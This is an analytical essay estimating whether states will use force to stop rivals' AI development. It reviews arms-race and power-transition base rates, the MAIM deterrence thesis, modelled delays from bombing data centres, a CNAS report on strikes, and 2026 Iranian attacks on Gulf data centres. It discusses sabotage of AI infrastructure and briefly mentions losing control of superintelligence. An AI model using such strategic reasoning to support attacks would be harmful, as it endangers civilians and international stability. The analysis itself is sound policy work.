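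Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised Wallace's coding and index, and could not reproduce his result. Most of Wallace's wars came from the two world wars, because he counted each pair of opposing countries as a separate war. His index could also be high when only one side was arming. In Diehl's analysis of 86 major-power disputes between 1816 and 1970, war followed 3 of the 13 disputes with an arms race (23%) and 9 of the 73 without one (12%). If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 30% of the time.

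Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, found a statistically significant link between arms races and escalation to war across several measures of arms races and several lists of disputes. In one test, which used Diehl's measure and 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26%), against 17 of the 204 without one (8%). If races made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. Removing the world war disputes did not change the findings much. Sample also found that many disputes that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

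Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states show a similar pattern. War followed 20 of the 95 confrontations with a mutual military build-up (21%) and 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). The measure of build-ups is still provisional.

Wallace's 82% is not credible as a base rate. Sample's 26% is much better, but it is the chance that a serious dispute becomes a war when both sides have been arming, so it leaves out races that never produced a dispute. It also covers wars over any issue. To get the chance of a war over technology, a forecaster would have to multiply the 26% by the chance of a serious dispute and by the share of such wars that technology causes, which these studies don't measure.

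### Why an arms race may not cause the war that follows

States often arm because they already expect to fight. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) therefore calls for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious (meaning that something else, such as a territorial dispute, causes both).

An invented example shows how misleading a spurious link can be. Suppose that disputes over territory become wars 30% of the time and other disputes 5% of the time, whether or not the two sides have been racing. Of 50 disputes with a race, 42 are over territory. Of 200 disputes without a race, 24 are. The expected numbers of wars are then:

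- with a race, 42 × 30% + 8 × 5% = 13 wars in 50 disputes, or 26%
- without a race, 24 × 30% + 176 × 5% = 16 wars in 200 disputes, or 8%

These percentages match Sample's, even though races have no effect in the example. But to match them, the example has to assume that territory is behind 84% of the disputes with a race and only 12% of the others. Real disputes may not be so lopsided, in which case part of the gap Sample found could be an effect of arming.

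Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, argues that arming changes how a country's leaders see a dispute and which policies they choose, because leaders share a realist culture that treats international politics as a contest of power.

*Military Spending and War*, which uses 75 years of data from many countries, finds that higher spending does not affect the risk of conflict in the short run, slightly reduces it in the long run, and makes wars deadlier. This does not refute Sample, because one country's spending is different from two rivals arming together before a dispute. But it is a good reason to doubt that weapons usually lead to war by themselves.

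Even if the link between arms races and war is spurious, a race may still be a warning sign of war. But a forecaster who has already raised an estimate because the United States and China are hostile to each other should not raise it by the full amount again because they are racing, since that would count the same evidence twice.

### Allison's 12 wars in 16 power transitions

Allison uses the term "Thucydides Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Allison's project at Harvard lists 16 such cases since 1500, and 12 of them (75%) ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as fighting that kills at least 1,000 people a year, and says the list is meant to include every case. Only six of the 95 wars between states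 since 1816 meet the project's criteria.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that the project never defines its key terms precisely and, for example, does not specify how large a "rapid shift" in power must be or how many years it can take. The project's website lists 14 more possible cases, of which seven ended in war. Adding them to the original 16 gives 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%. If war and peace were equally likely, there would be a 4% chance of at least 12 wars in 16 cases, but a 10% chance of at least 19 in 30. The longer list is therefore weaker evidence that war is the usual outcome.

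*Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) lists peaceful transitions that Allison left out, such as Japan's economy overtaking those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's later overtaking all four. It also lists wars he left out, including the Opium Wars and the Spanish-American War. RSIS (2019), a school of international studies in Singapore, asks why the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria, which also ended in war. Adding the missing peaceful transitions would lower the rate of war and adding the missing wars would raise it, so correcting the list would not necessarily lower the rate overall. The omissions show how much the 75% depends on the judgement of whoever draws up the list.

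Hanania also argues that the list is biased because it includes only countries that were already antagonists. He compares this to using fights between the most aggressive people in a bar to predict whether any two people will fight. The objection is good against claims about rising powers in general, but weaker against a forecast about the United States and China, which are already rivals.

A bigger problem is that most of the cases come from before nuclear weapons, satellite surveillance and instant communication between leaders. Of the cases since 1950 on the longer list, only one in seven (14%) led to war. Allison has agreed that his list is too small to support claims about laws or regularities, but he has also written that, judging by history, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not".

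The 75% figure also covers a much longer period than most AI forecasts. If each rivalry lasted 50 years, 75% would correspond to a yearly rate of about 0.028, and one in seven to about 0.003. These wars were also mostly about land, trade and thrones. For example, Japan attacked Russia in 1904 over Manchuria and Korea, and the Dutch and English fought over trade and control of the seas.

### Comparing the reference classes

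Peacetime technology races between major powers can form another reference class. Britain and Germany competed at sea from 1898 to 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in computers, missiles and space from about 1949 to 1991, and the United States and China have openly fought over chips since 2022. In these roughly 62 years of rivalry, neither side attacked the other's programme to stop it. Adding half an event, as the Jeffreys rule does, gives a yearly rate of 0.008. Counting the blockade of Cuba as one event gives 0.016.

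| Reference class | Events | Cases | Rate | AI would fit if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology (the United States against the Soviet Union, Japan and China) | 0 armed attacks | 3 rivalries | Near zero | it shifted power slowly and its benefits spread widely |
| Peacetime technology races between major powers | 0, or 1 with Cuba | About 62 years | 0.008 or 0.016 a year | the leading states could all retaliate heavily |
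| Nuclear programmes in peacetime | 4 attacks | About 300 programme-years | 0.013 a year | it promised a decisive weapon and an attack could set it back |
| Major-power disputes with an arms race | 14 wars | 53 disputes | 26% per dispute | the rivals were already in a serious dispute |
| Power transitions since 1500 | 12 wars | 16 rivalries | 75% per rivalry | it let one power displace another and nuclear weapons did not deter war |
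| Power transitions since 1950 | 1 war | 7 rivalries | 14% per rivalry | it let one power displace another and nuclear weapons still deterred war |

Much of the difference between these rates comes from what they measure. The first three rows count attacks meant to stop a technology, and the last three count wars fought for any reason. The first three are better starting points for a question about force over AI. The last three are more useful for estimating how likely the United States and China are to fight at all.

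To choose among the first three rows, forecasters need to compare the conditions that make an attack attractive. Burdette and Demelash do this in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. The most important condition is probably how suddenly a government expects to lose power. Governments never expected a rival's next computer to leave them defenceless within a few years. If a government came to expect that of a rival's AI, the peaceful history of computers would be a poor guide. Germany's fear of the Russian army in 1914 would be a closer precedent, although neither country had nuclear weapons to deter the other.

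## Does the nuclear comparison carry over to AI?

The nuclear record is a good guide to AI only if governments come to fear a rival's AI as much as they have feared a rival's bomb, and can do as much to stop it. The best-known argument that they will is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They modelled their thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

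Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. They also recommend making this threat clearer and more stable, so that nobody attempts such a bid. Forecasters mostly need the prediction, but the recommendation matters too, because a government that followed it would issue warnings, and Metaculus might count some of them as threats.

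The prediction depends on four claims: sole control of superintelligence would threaten rivals' survival, the rivals would see it coming, they could stop it, and they would accept the risk of war.

### Would superintelligence threaten a rival's survival?

A small lead in AI could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research themselves. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes what this might mean for China if the United States were ahead. With a large enough lead, the United States could interfere with Chinese projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage that China could not match. China would also be in danger if the United States lost control of its superintelligence, whatever American leaders had intended.

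The best objection is that China has nuclear weapons. In a commentary on AGI and conquest, LawAI notes that a nuclear power can retaliate even after an enemy has attacked it (a "second strike"), so trying to conquer one would be extremely dangerous, however good the attacker's AI. Delaney adds that governments can keep nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

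Supporters of MAIM reply that superintelligence might invent weapons that make a disarming first strike possible, or run factories that build a thousand interceptors for every enemy missile. Nobody knows whether either is feasible. CNAS is sceptical about an earlier step in the argument. A state would still have to convert AGI into wealth and power, which CNAS warns could sometimes prove unworkable.

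A secure nuclear arsenal protects a state from the worst consequences of losing the AI race, so the state has less reason to attack a rival's AI program. But if the rival's AI began to threaten the arsenal itself, the state would have a strong reason to act while its missiles still worked.

People's views on what the first country to reach AGI would gain seem to shape the policies they favour. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US government on an AGI crisis. These views affected how seriously participants considered options that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

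### Would rivals see it coming?

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because it has capable spies and American companies probably can't keep them out. China might still find out too late if AI improved very suddenly, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

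But Chinese leaders could know exactly what an American laboratory had built and still misjudge what it would lead to. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it. However, Delaney argues that China's awareness should grow a lot as AI becomes more capable and its effects more visible.

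Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that MAD works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as parts of successful deterrence, and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the necessary conditions. The usual proposed red line is the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Delaney considers even this fuzzy, and notes that a state could add compute so gradually that its rival would never have an obvious moment to intervene.

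Delaney also gives the other side's answer that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably send more jets if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. A state could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate.

The comparison with MAD is misleading because under MAD states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop an AI project before it is finished, as Israel did with reactors in Iraq and Syria. Israel had no agreed red line in those cases, or when it attacked Iran in 2025. The lack of a red line is therefore a good reason to doubt that MAIM would deter anyone, but it is weak evidence that states won't attack. It may even make an attack more likely, because a state that doesn't know where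 the line is can cross it by accident.

### How much delay would an attack cause?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage. A 2026 quantitative model tests part of this claim by estimating how far destroying compute would set back the United States or China.

The model starts with the effective compute needed to train a superintelligent system. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so an algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles it. The model projects when each country would reach that target without an attack, then removes some of that country's compute on a chosen date and recalculates. It assumes that tighter controls on imports and smuggling reduce China's share of the world's compute from about 14% to 9% before the attack.

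| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One attack destroys 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| One attack disables chip production | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| One attack does both | A similar peak delay, but attacks remain effective later in AI development |
| The attacker does both, then keeps destroying 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

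In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. The modeller's rough estimate for attacks in general is a delay of one to five years.

Destroying most of a country's chips may achieve little if the country can keep making more, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country's compute triples every year, and call the amount on the day of the attack 1. Without an attack, the country would have 3ᵗ after t years. An attack that destroys 90% of the chips but leaves production alone reduces this to 3ᵗ − 0.9. The country is back to 1 when 3ᵗ = 1.9, which takes about seven months. If superintelligence needed nine times the original amount, the country would have reached it in two years without the attack. The attack would delay it by only about one month, because most of the chips it needed had not yet been made when the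 attack came.

If the attack also cut all future chip production by 90%, the country would always have a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and would reach any compute target about 2.1 years late (ln 10/ln 3). But its government could shorten the delay by reassigning surviving chips to the leading laboratory. If that laboratory had been using a quarter of the country's compute and now got 90% of what was left, it would have 36% of the compute it would have had without the attack, and its delay would be about 11 months.

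The 2026 model gives a similar result. When the government hands nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading company, the combined attack causes almost no delay. After a weaker attack, that company could have more compute for research than if nobody had attacked.

These estimates assume that the target keeps racing, whatever the cost. Private investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres that a foreign air force could bomb, and if the government did not replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up its own improvement. If it didn't, losing compute might set the target back for longer. On the other hand, the estimates leave out how hard it would be to destroy dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country.

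The value of a delay depends on who attacks. Epoch AI and CAISI estimate that China is seven or eight months behind, so an attack that delayed the United States by a year could in principle put China ahead. But the modeller considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible. China would have to hit more targets with less ability to strike overseas, it would damage its own chip supply, and American retaliation would probably leave it further behind. The United States is better able to attack but has less to gain unless China overtakes it.

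This imbalance is a problem for MAIM's stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that rivals can stop each other, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists sufficient visibility and sabotage capability on each side as conditions for stability. If China can't do much damage by force, the United States has little reason to slow down, although China might still have effective cyber options.

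Attacks are also hard to time, because they cause the most delay when they come early, when there is little evidence that the rival is close to superintelligence. An attack could also convince the target that it needs superintelligence for its own security, and lead it to move the work into hardened facilities under military control. Some scholars think Iraq reacted in much the same way to the bombing of its Osirak reactor.

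### Would a state accept the risk of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restating the central prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Delaney argues that China would not stay passive because governments value their own survival above almost everything else, and China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty after gaining such an advantage.

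The United States could promise restraint, but no outside pressure could make it keep that promise once it was dominant. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. Delaney suggests that the United States might get around it by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. The AI itself would then enforce the promise, which would be unusual for a treaty guarantee. But China would have to trust that the training had worked, and the United States might be unwilling to constrain itself in this way.

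Fear of escalation is the strongest reason to expect restraint. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney notes that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. China may also think it can catch up by copying American advances or stealing trained models, and so see no need to attack. Defenders of MAIM answer that strategic thinking can change quickly, as it did after the invention of nuclear weapons, and that a state would start with small, deniable attacks. This answer is persuasive for cyberattacks, which are already common, but much less so for the open bombing of a nuclear-armed rival.

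MAIM also works only if the country under attack gives way. Delaney thinks that American voters would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But the United States might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff, because many of China's past "final warnings" had few consequences. Hawks could also prevail by portraying any concession as weakness.

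Delaney puts numbers on these steps:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone gets superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 25% |

Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM will come about. Lowering each of the three probabilities behind that estimate by ten percentage points reduces it to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%.

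The difference between 42% and 25% is more important for forecasts of war. It implies a 17% chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to open war. However, these figures have no deadline and include cyberattacks and covert sabotage, so they can't be compared directly with a forecast of armed force by 2030. To derive such a forecast from them, one would have to estimate how likely the United States is to get close to superintelligence by then and what share of Chinese attacks would be open.

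Delaney simplifies by treating the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. The roles could be reversed, and Russia may have a stronger motive to attack than China because it can't compete in AI. Russia also has an arsenal large enough to make its threats credible.

### Comparing AI with a nuclear programme

The table compares the AI programmes of the United States and China with the nuclear programmes that states have attacked in peacetime.

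| Feature | Attacked nuclear programmes | American and Chinese AI | Effect on the chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Buildings often visible, but some sites secret or underground | Large data centres visible, but not what runs inside them | Unclear |
| Recognisable threshold | Weapons-grade material or a test | None that everyone accepts | Unclear |
| Concentration | One reactor in Iraq and in Syria, several sites in Iran | Dozens of large sites, plus chip factories | Lower |
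| Civilian use | Limited | Extensive | Lower |
| Speed of rebuilding | Usually years | Months to a few years | Lower |
| Power to retaliate | Conventional weapons at most | Nuclear weapons | Much lower |

The visibility of data centres could raise or lower the risk of an attack. Satellites can photograph large data centres, so an attacker would know where many of its targets were. But satellite images wouldn't show whether a data centre was training a superintelligent system or answering customers' questions, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a country has enriched its uranium. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable", which would make it hard for any government to decide when to act.

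Civilian use of AI infrastructure makes an attack more damaging for everyone, because it could disrupt banks and hospitals. A raid on an unfuelled reactor, such as Israel's on Osirak, does not. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is also closely tied to both economic and military power, so a strike might look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

The current building boom is the main reason to expect fast rebuilding. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year, or roughly 2% of US GDP. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. No country attacked over its nuclear programme had resources on this scale.

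The target's power to retaliate is the most important of the six. The leading AI programmes belong to nuclear-armed countries, so the closest precedents are the four rivalries in which a state held back from striking a nuclear-armed or great-power target, rather than the four peacetime attacks on weaker targets.

Higher stakes could make an attack over AI more likely. A country's first nuclear bomb mainly makes that country harder to attack, and the United States lived with Soviet and Chinese bombs for decades. If MAIM's supporters are right, superintelligence could leave other countries unable to deter an attack. A government that believed this would think it had more to lose than Israel did in 1981, and could rationally accept a greater risk of war.

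Experts disagree about whether nuclear weapons are the right comparison for AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory from Cold War strategy to model competition between the United States and China. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* instead groups AGI with "non-kinetic" technologies, such as the internet and radio, which don't destroy anything by themselves. People also compared some of those technologies with nuclear weapons when they were new, and scholars later judged the comparisons misleading. This is a reason to be cautious about the nuclear comparison, but AI's supporters and critics both expect it to do things that radio never could, and governments will act on what they expect.

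### What the CNAS report recommends

The idea of striking data centres reached a wider audience in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive. He considers the choices Washington and Beijing would face before either has it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do.

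CNAS makes nine recommendations, none of which calls for bombing. The closest is for the US government to simulate a crisis and work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The rest are more conventional, such as tracking China's progress, keeping American technology out of its AI programme and setting up diplomatic channels with allies and with China.

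Press coverage focused on the options that Stokes discusses elsewhere. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leader's AGI systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to press accounts, Stokes also wrote that conventional weapons could destroy data centres and included preventive strikes among the extreme measures to consider. Stokes warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries and could start a general war.

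Stokes was more specific at an online event in early September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is a call for planning, which does not show that a government would use force, since governments plan for many wars they never fight.

The report is weak evidence that an attack is likely. Stokes no longer works for the government, so the proposal would not count as serious consideration of an attack under Fuhrmann and Kreps's standard, or as a threat under the Metaculus standard. But the report shows that mainstream American experts now discuss strikes on China's AI as a policy option, which could be an early step towards official planning.

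William Hartung, an arms policy analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit group in Washington, called the idea "the height of recklessness". He objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that they would punish China for how it might or might not use its data centres in the future. Every preventive strike involves uncertainty about future use, and that did not stop Israel from attacking Iraq. The danger of nuclear war is the stronger objection, because Israel did not face it.

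Chinese-language media also reacted angrily. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), 华侨网, a news site for overseas Chinese, accused the report of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that think tanks don't make US policy, but argued that public discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. A Chinese news video, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026, roughly "AI expert: reckless talk of attacking Chinese data centres shows the US is getting desperate"), featured Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

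These reactions treat the proposal as a sign of American hostility or weakness, and the article contains no counter-threat. Even so, a rival that expects an attack has a reason to hide and harden its data centres, so talk of strikes could make its AI programme harder to monitor before anyone has decided to attack it.

### Alternatives to force

A government that fears a rival's AI has several options that are cheaper and safer than an attack. The better these options work, the less likely the government is to use force.

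The United States relies heavily on export controls. A CNAS report (2025) recommends keeping frontier AI training in the United States and its closest allies, and denying China compute that would give it meaningful military or strategic advantages. Export controls carry little risk of war and, unlike a single strike, keep working as the rival expands. But China has stayed within months of the frontier despite them. They also work only for the side that controls the supply. China could restrict exports of rare earths and other critical materials, but the United States would probably find substitutes for those more easily than China could for advanced chips.

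Espionage could remove China's motive for an attack. If China can steal the best American models soon after they appear, the United States will never be far enough ahead to threaten China's survival. China's shortage of compute limits this strategy, since it might not be able to run stolen models on the same scale. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting American laboratories and that these laboratories remain dangerously vulnerable to theft and sabotage. The United States would find it harder to rely on spying. Stokes acknowledges that, for decades, American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets.

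Better security therefore makes spying harder and leaves a worried rival with fewer peaceful ways to keep up, a drawback its advocates seldom discuss. Arnold wants laboratories to protect their models with military-grade safeguards, which would preserve the American lead. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might instead recommend leaving security below the highest level, so that rivals could see what was happening and use cyberattacks rather than missiles. For most purposes Arnold has the better case, because weak security would also help criminals and terrorists.

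Cyber operations are deniable, kill few people and are already a regular practice of states, but they have a similar problem. An attack can reveal the flaw it used, and the defender can then fix it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A government that could no longer rely on covert sabotage or cyberattacks could then have to choose between open force and doing nothing.

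Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances instead of trying to prevent them. They recommend making the country's AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. This approach doesn't require winning the race or slowing it down. It also gives a government less reason to attack preventively, because the government would expect to lose less if its rival got ahead. Its weakness is that nobody can be sure which defences would work against superintelligence.

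An agreement to slow down together would address the fear more directly, but each side would need to check that the other was complying. Delaney thinks that sound verification could make such an agreement stable, and that without it each side would be tempted to cheat first. The Cold War offers some encouragement, because the superpower rivalry eventually led to limits on strategic arsenals and treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation (Hoover Institution working paper, 2026). But those agreements took decades, and inspectors could count missiles more easily than they can judge what a data centre is doing. Perry World House's examples of controls on non-kinetic technologies are also modest. They include UN reports and confidence-building measures, but no treaty to stop cyberattacks.

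According to CNAS, US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They planned to discuss AI again in Washington that September. Stokes expected no breakthrough there and said the best case would be for both sides to find the talks "constructive". Such a channel can't provide verification, but it could help prevent a false alarm about superintelligence from leading to an attack.

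## Data centres struck in the 2026 Iran war

Before 2026, forecasters had almost no past attacks on data centres to count. In the war that began on 28 February, Iran hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, and an airstrike hit a university computing centre in Tehran that reportedly held AI hardware. No government is known to have said it carried out any of these attacks to slow another country's AI development.

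### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to companies and governments. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. AWS at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire at one site, and blamed drones the next day, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

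Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps in the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. The disruption stayed local, partly because AWS spreads its services over many sites. But repairs have been slow. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline in mid-September.

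Iran's Fars News Agency, which is linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out how such centres were "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the US military does run some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military work.

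Iran also had economic reasons. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 analysis by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, argues that Iran used the strikes to punish important American companies and their customers in the region, and to warn that more would follow if its demands were not met. None of these aims depended on how fast American or Emirati AI was advancing.

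Many news reports called these the first deliberate airstrikes on data centres. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* disagrees, because Iran had hit a Microsoft data centre in Be'er Sheva, Israel, during the 2025 war. The IRGC argued then that Microsoft was a combatant, and Fars gave much the same reason in 2026.

### Iran's threats and later attacks

On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies as targets, most of them American technology firms, and told people to stay at least a kilometre from their sites in the Middle East. The Next Web (2026) reports that the IRGC's statement accused American computing and AI companies of helping the United States and Israel find and kill Iranian officials, calling them "the key element in designing and tracking terror targets". The list also included Boeing, General Electric and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so the companies did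 not all work on AI.

Two days later the IRGC said it had destroyed an Amazon computing centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*, but only the IRGC has claimed that the site was destroyed. According to the Modern War Institute analysis, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes.

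The threat most relevant to AI rivalry came on 3 April, when IRGC general Ebrahim Zolfaghari showed satellite images of Stargate UAE in a video. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion AI data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Zolfaghari threatened "complete and utter annihilation" of a list of targets if the United States carried out its threat to bomb Iranian power plants, as quoted in TechRadar's *Iran is threatening to bomb the $30 billion Stargate AI data center*. The data centre is near an air base that hosts American troops, and its exact location had not been public.

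Fighting resumed in July after President Trump declared a ceasefire over. The IRGC then claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*), and AWS's public status page did not confirm it. The IRGC gave two reasons for the attack, neither of which concerned AI. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) reports that the IRGC called it retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IRGC also said the attack was part of an operation to clear radars and air defences from the region.

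### The strike on Sharif University

Early on 6 April, an airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, which is often compared to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This strike matters more to forecasters than the Amazon strikes because the centre may have been important to Iran's AI work.

The strike is well established. A professor told visiting Associated Press reporters that it had severely damaged Sharif University of Technology's digital infrastructure and taken down all its web services, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). In an open letter, the university's president blamed the United States and Israel and wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. The strike killed no one.

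The evidence that the strike hit AI hardware is weaker. It comes mainly from Tasnim and Fars, two news agencies with links to the IRGC. Tasnim reported damage to a facility for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and Fars reported that the centre supported Iran's national AI platform. CNN and other outlets repeated these reports, citing the agencies. The president's letter does not mention AI or GPUs. However, Hearst, writing for Middle East Eye with a correspondent in Tehran, also reports damage to buildings that housed an AI centre. The number and type of GPUs are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the strike set back Iranian AI.

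Sharif officials said the attackers were targeting AI research and scientific progress, according to CW Pakistan's *Iran University Claims US Israel Attack Targeted AI Research And Scientific Progress* (2026), but Iran had an obvious interest in presenting the strike as an attack on science. Israel generally said it bombed universities because they contained military infrastructure. For example, Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026) reports that the Israeli army said it struck Imam Hossein University, which the IRGC runs, because of advanced weapons research there.

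A similar explanation is plausible for Sharif. Ramezani (2026) notes in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* that Sharif has been under sanctions over research with military uses. Strikes also hit some 30 Iranian universities during the war, so the computing centre was one target among many. It is unclear from the choice of building whether the attackers wanted to destroy Iran's AI capacity, its military research, its internet services or all three.

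### Do any of these events meet the Metaculus criteria?

To count under the Metaculus question, an act or threat of aggression must be made explicitly because of the target state's AI advances. The table shows whether each event meets this criterion.

| Event in 2026 | Force or threat? | Attacker's stated reason | Does it meet the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian strikes on AWS, 1 March | Force | Data centres' support for American military and intelligence work | No |
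| IRGC list of 18 companies, 31 March | Threat | Companies' alleged role in assassinations | Probably not |
| IRGC attack on Amazon in Bahrain, early April | Force | Retaliation for assassinations | Probably not |
| Threat to Stargate UAE, 3 April | Threat | Retaliation if the United States bombed power plants | No |
| Strike on Sharif University, 6 April | Force | None known for the computing centre | No |
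| Claimed missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain, July | Force, unconfirmed | Retaliation for strikes at Darkhovin, and clearing air defences | No |

Iran could argue that its attacks were not aggression because the Gulf states had joined the war by hosting American forces, and the United States and Israel could claim self-defence. Settling this would not change the result, because in every case the motive is either unknown or something other than stopping AI progress.

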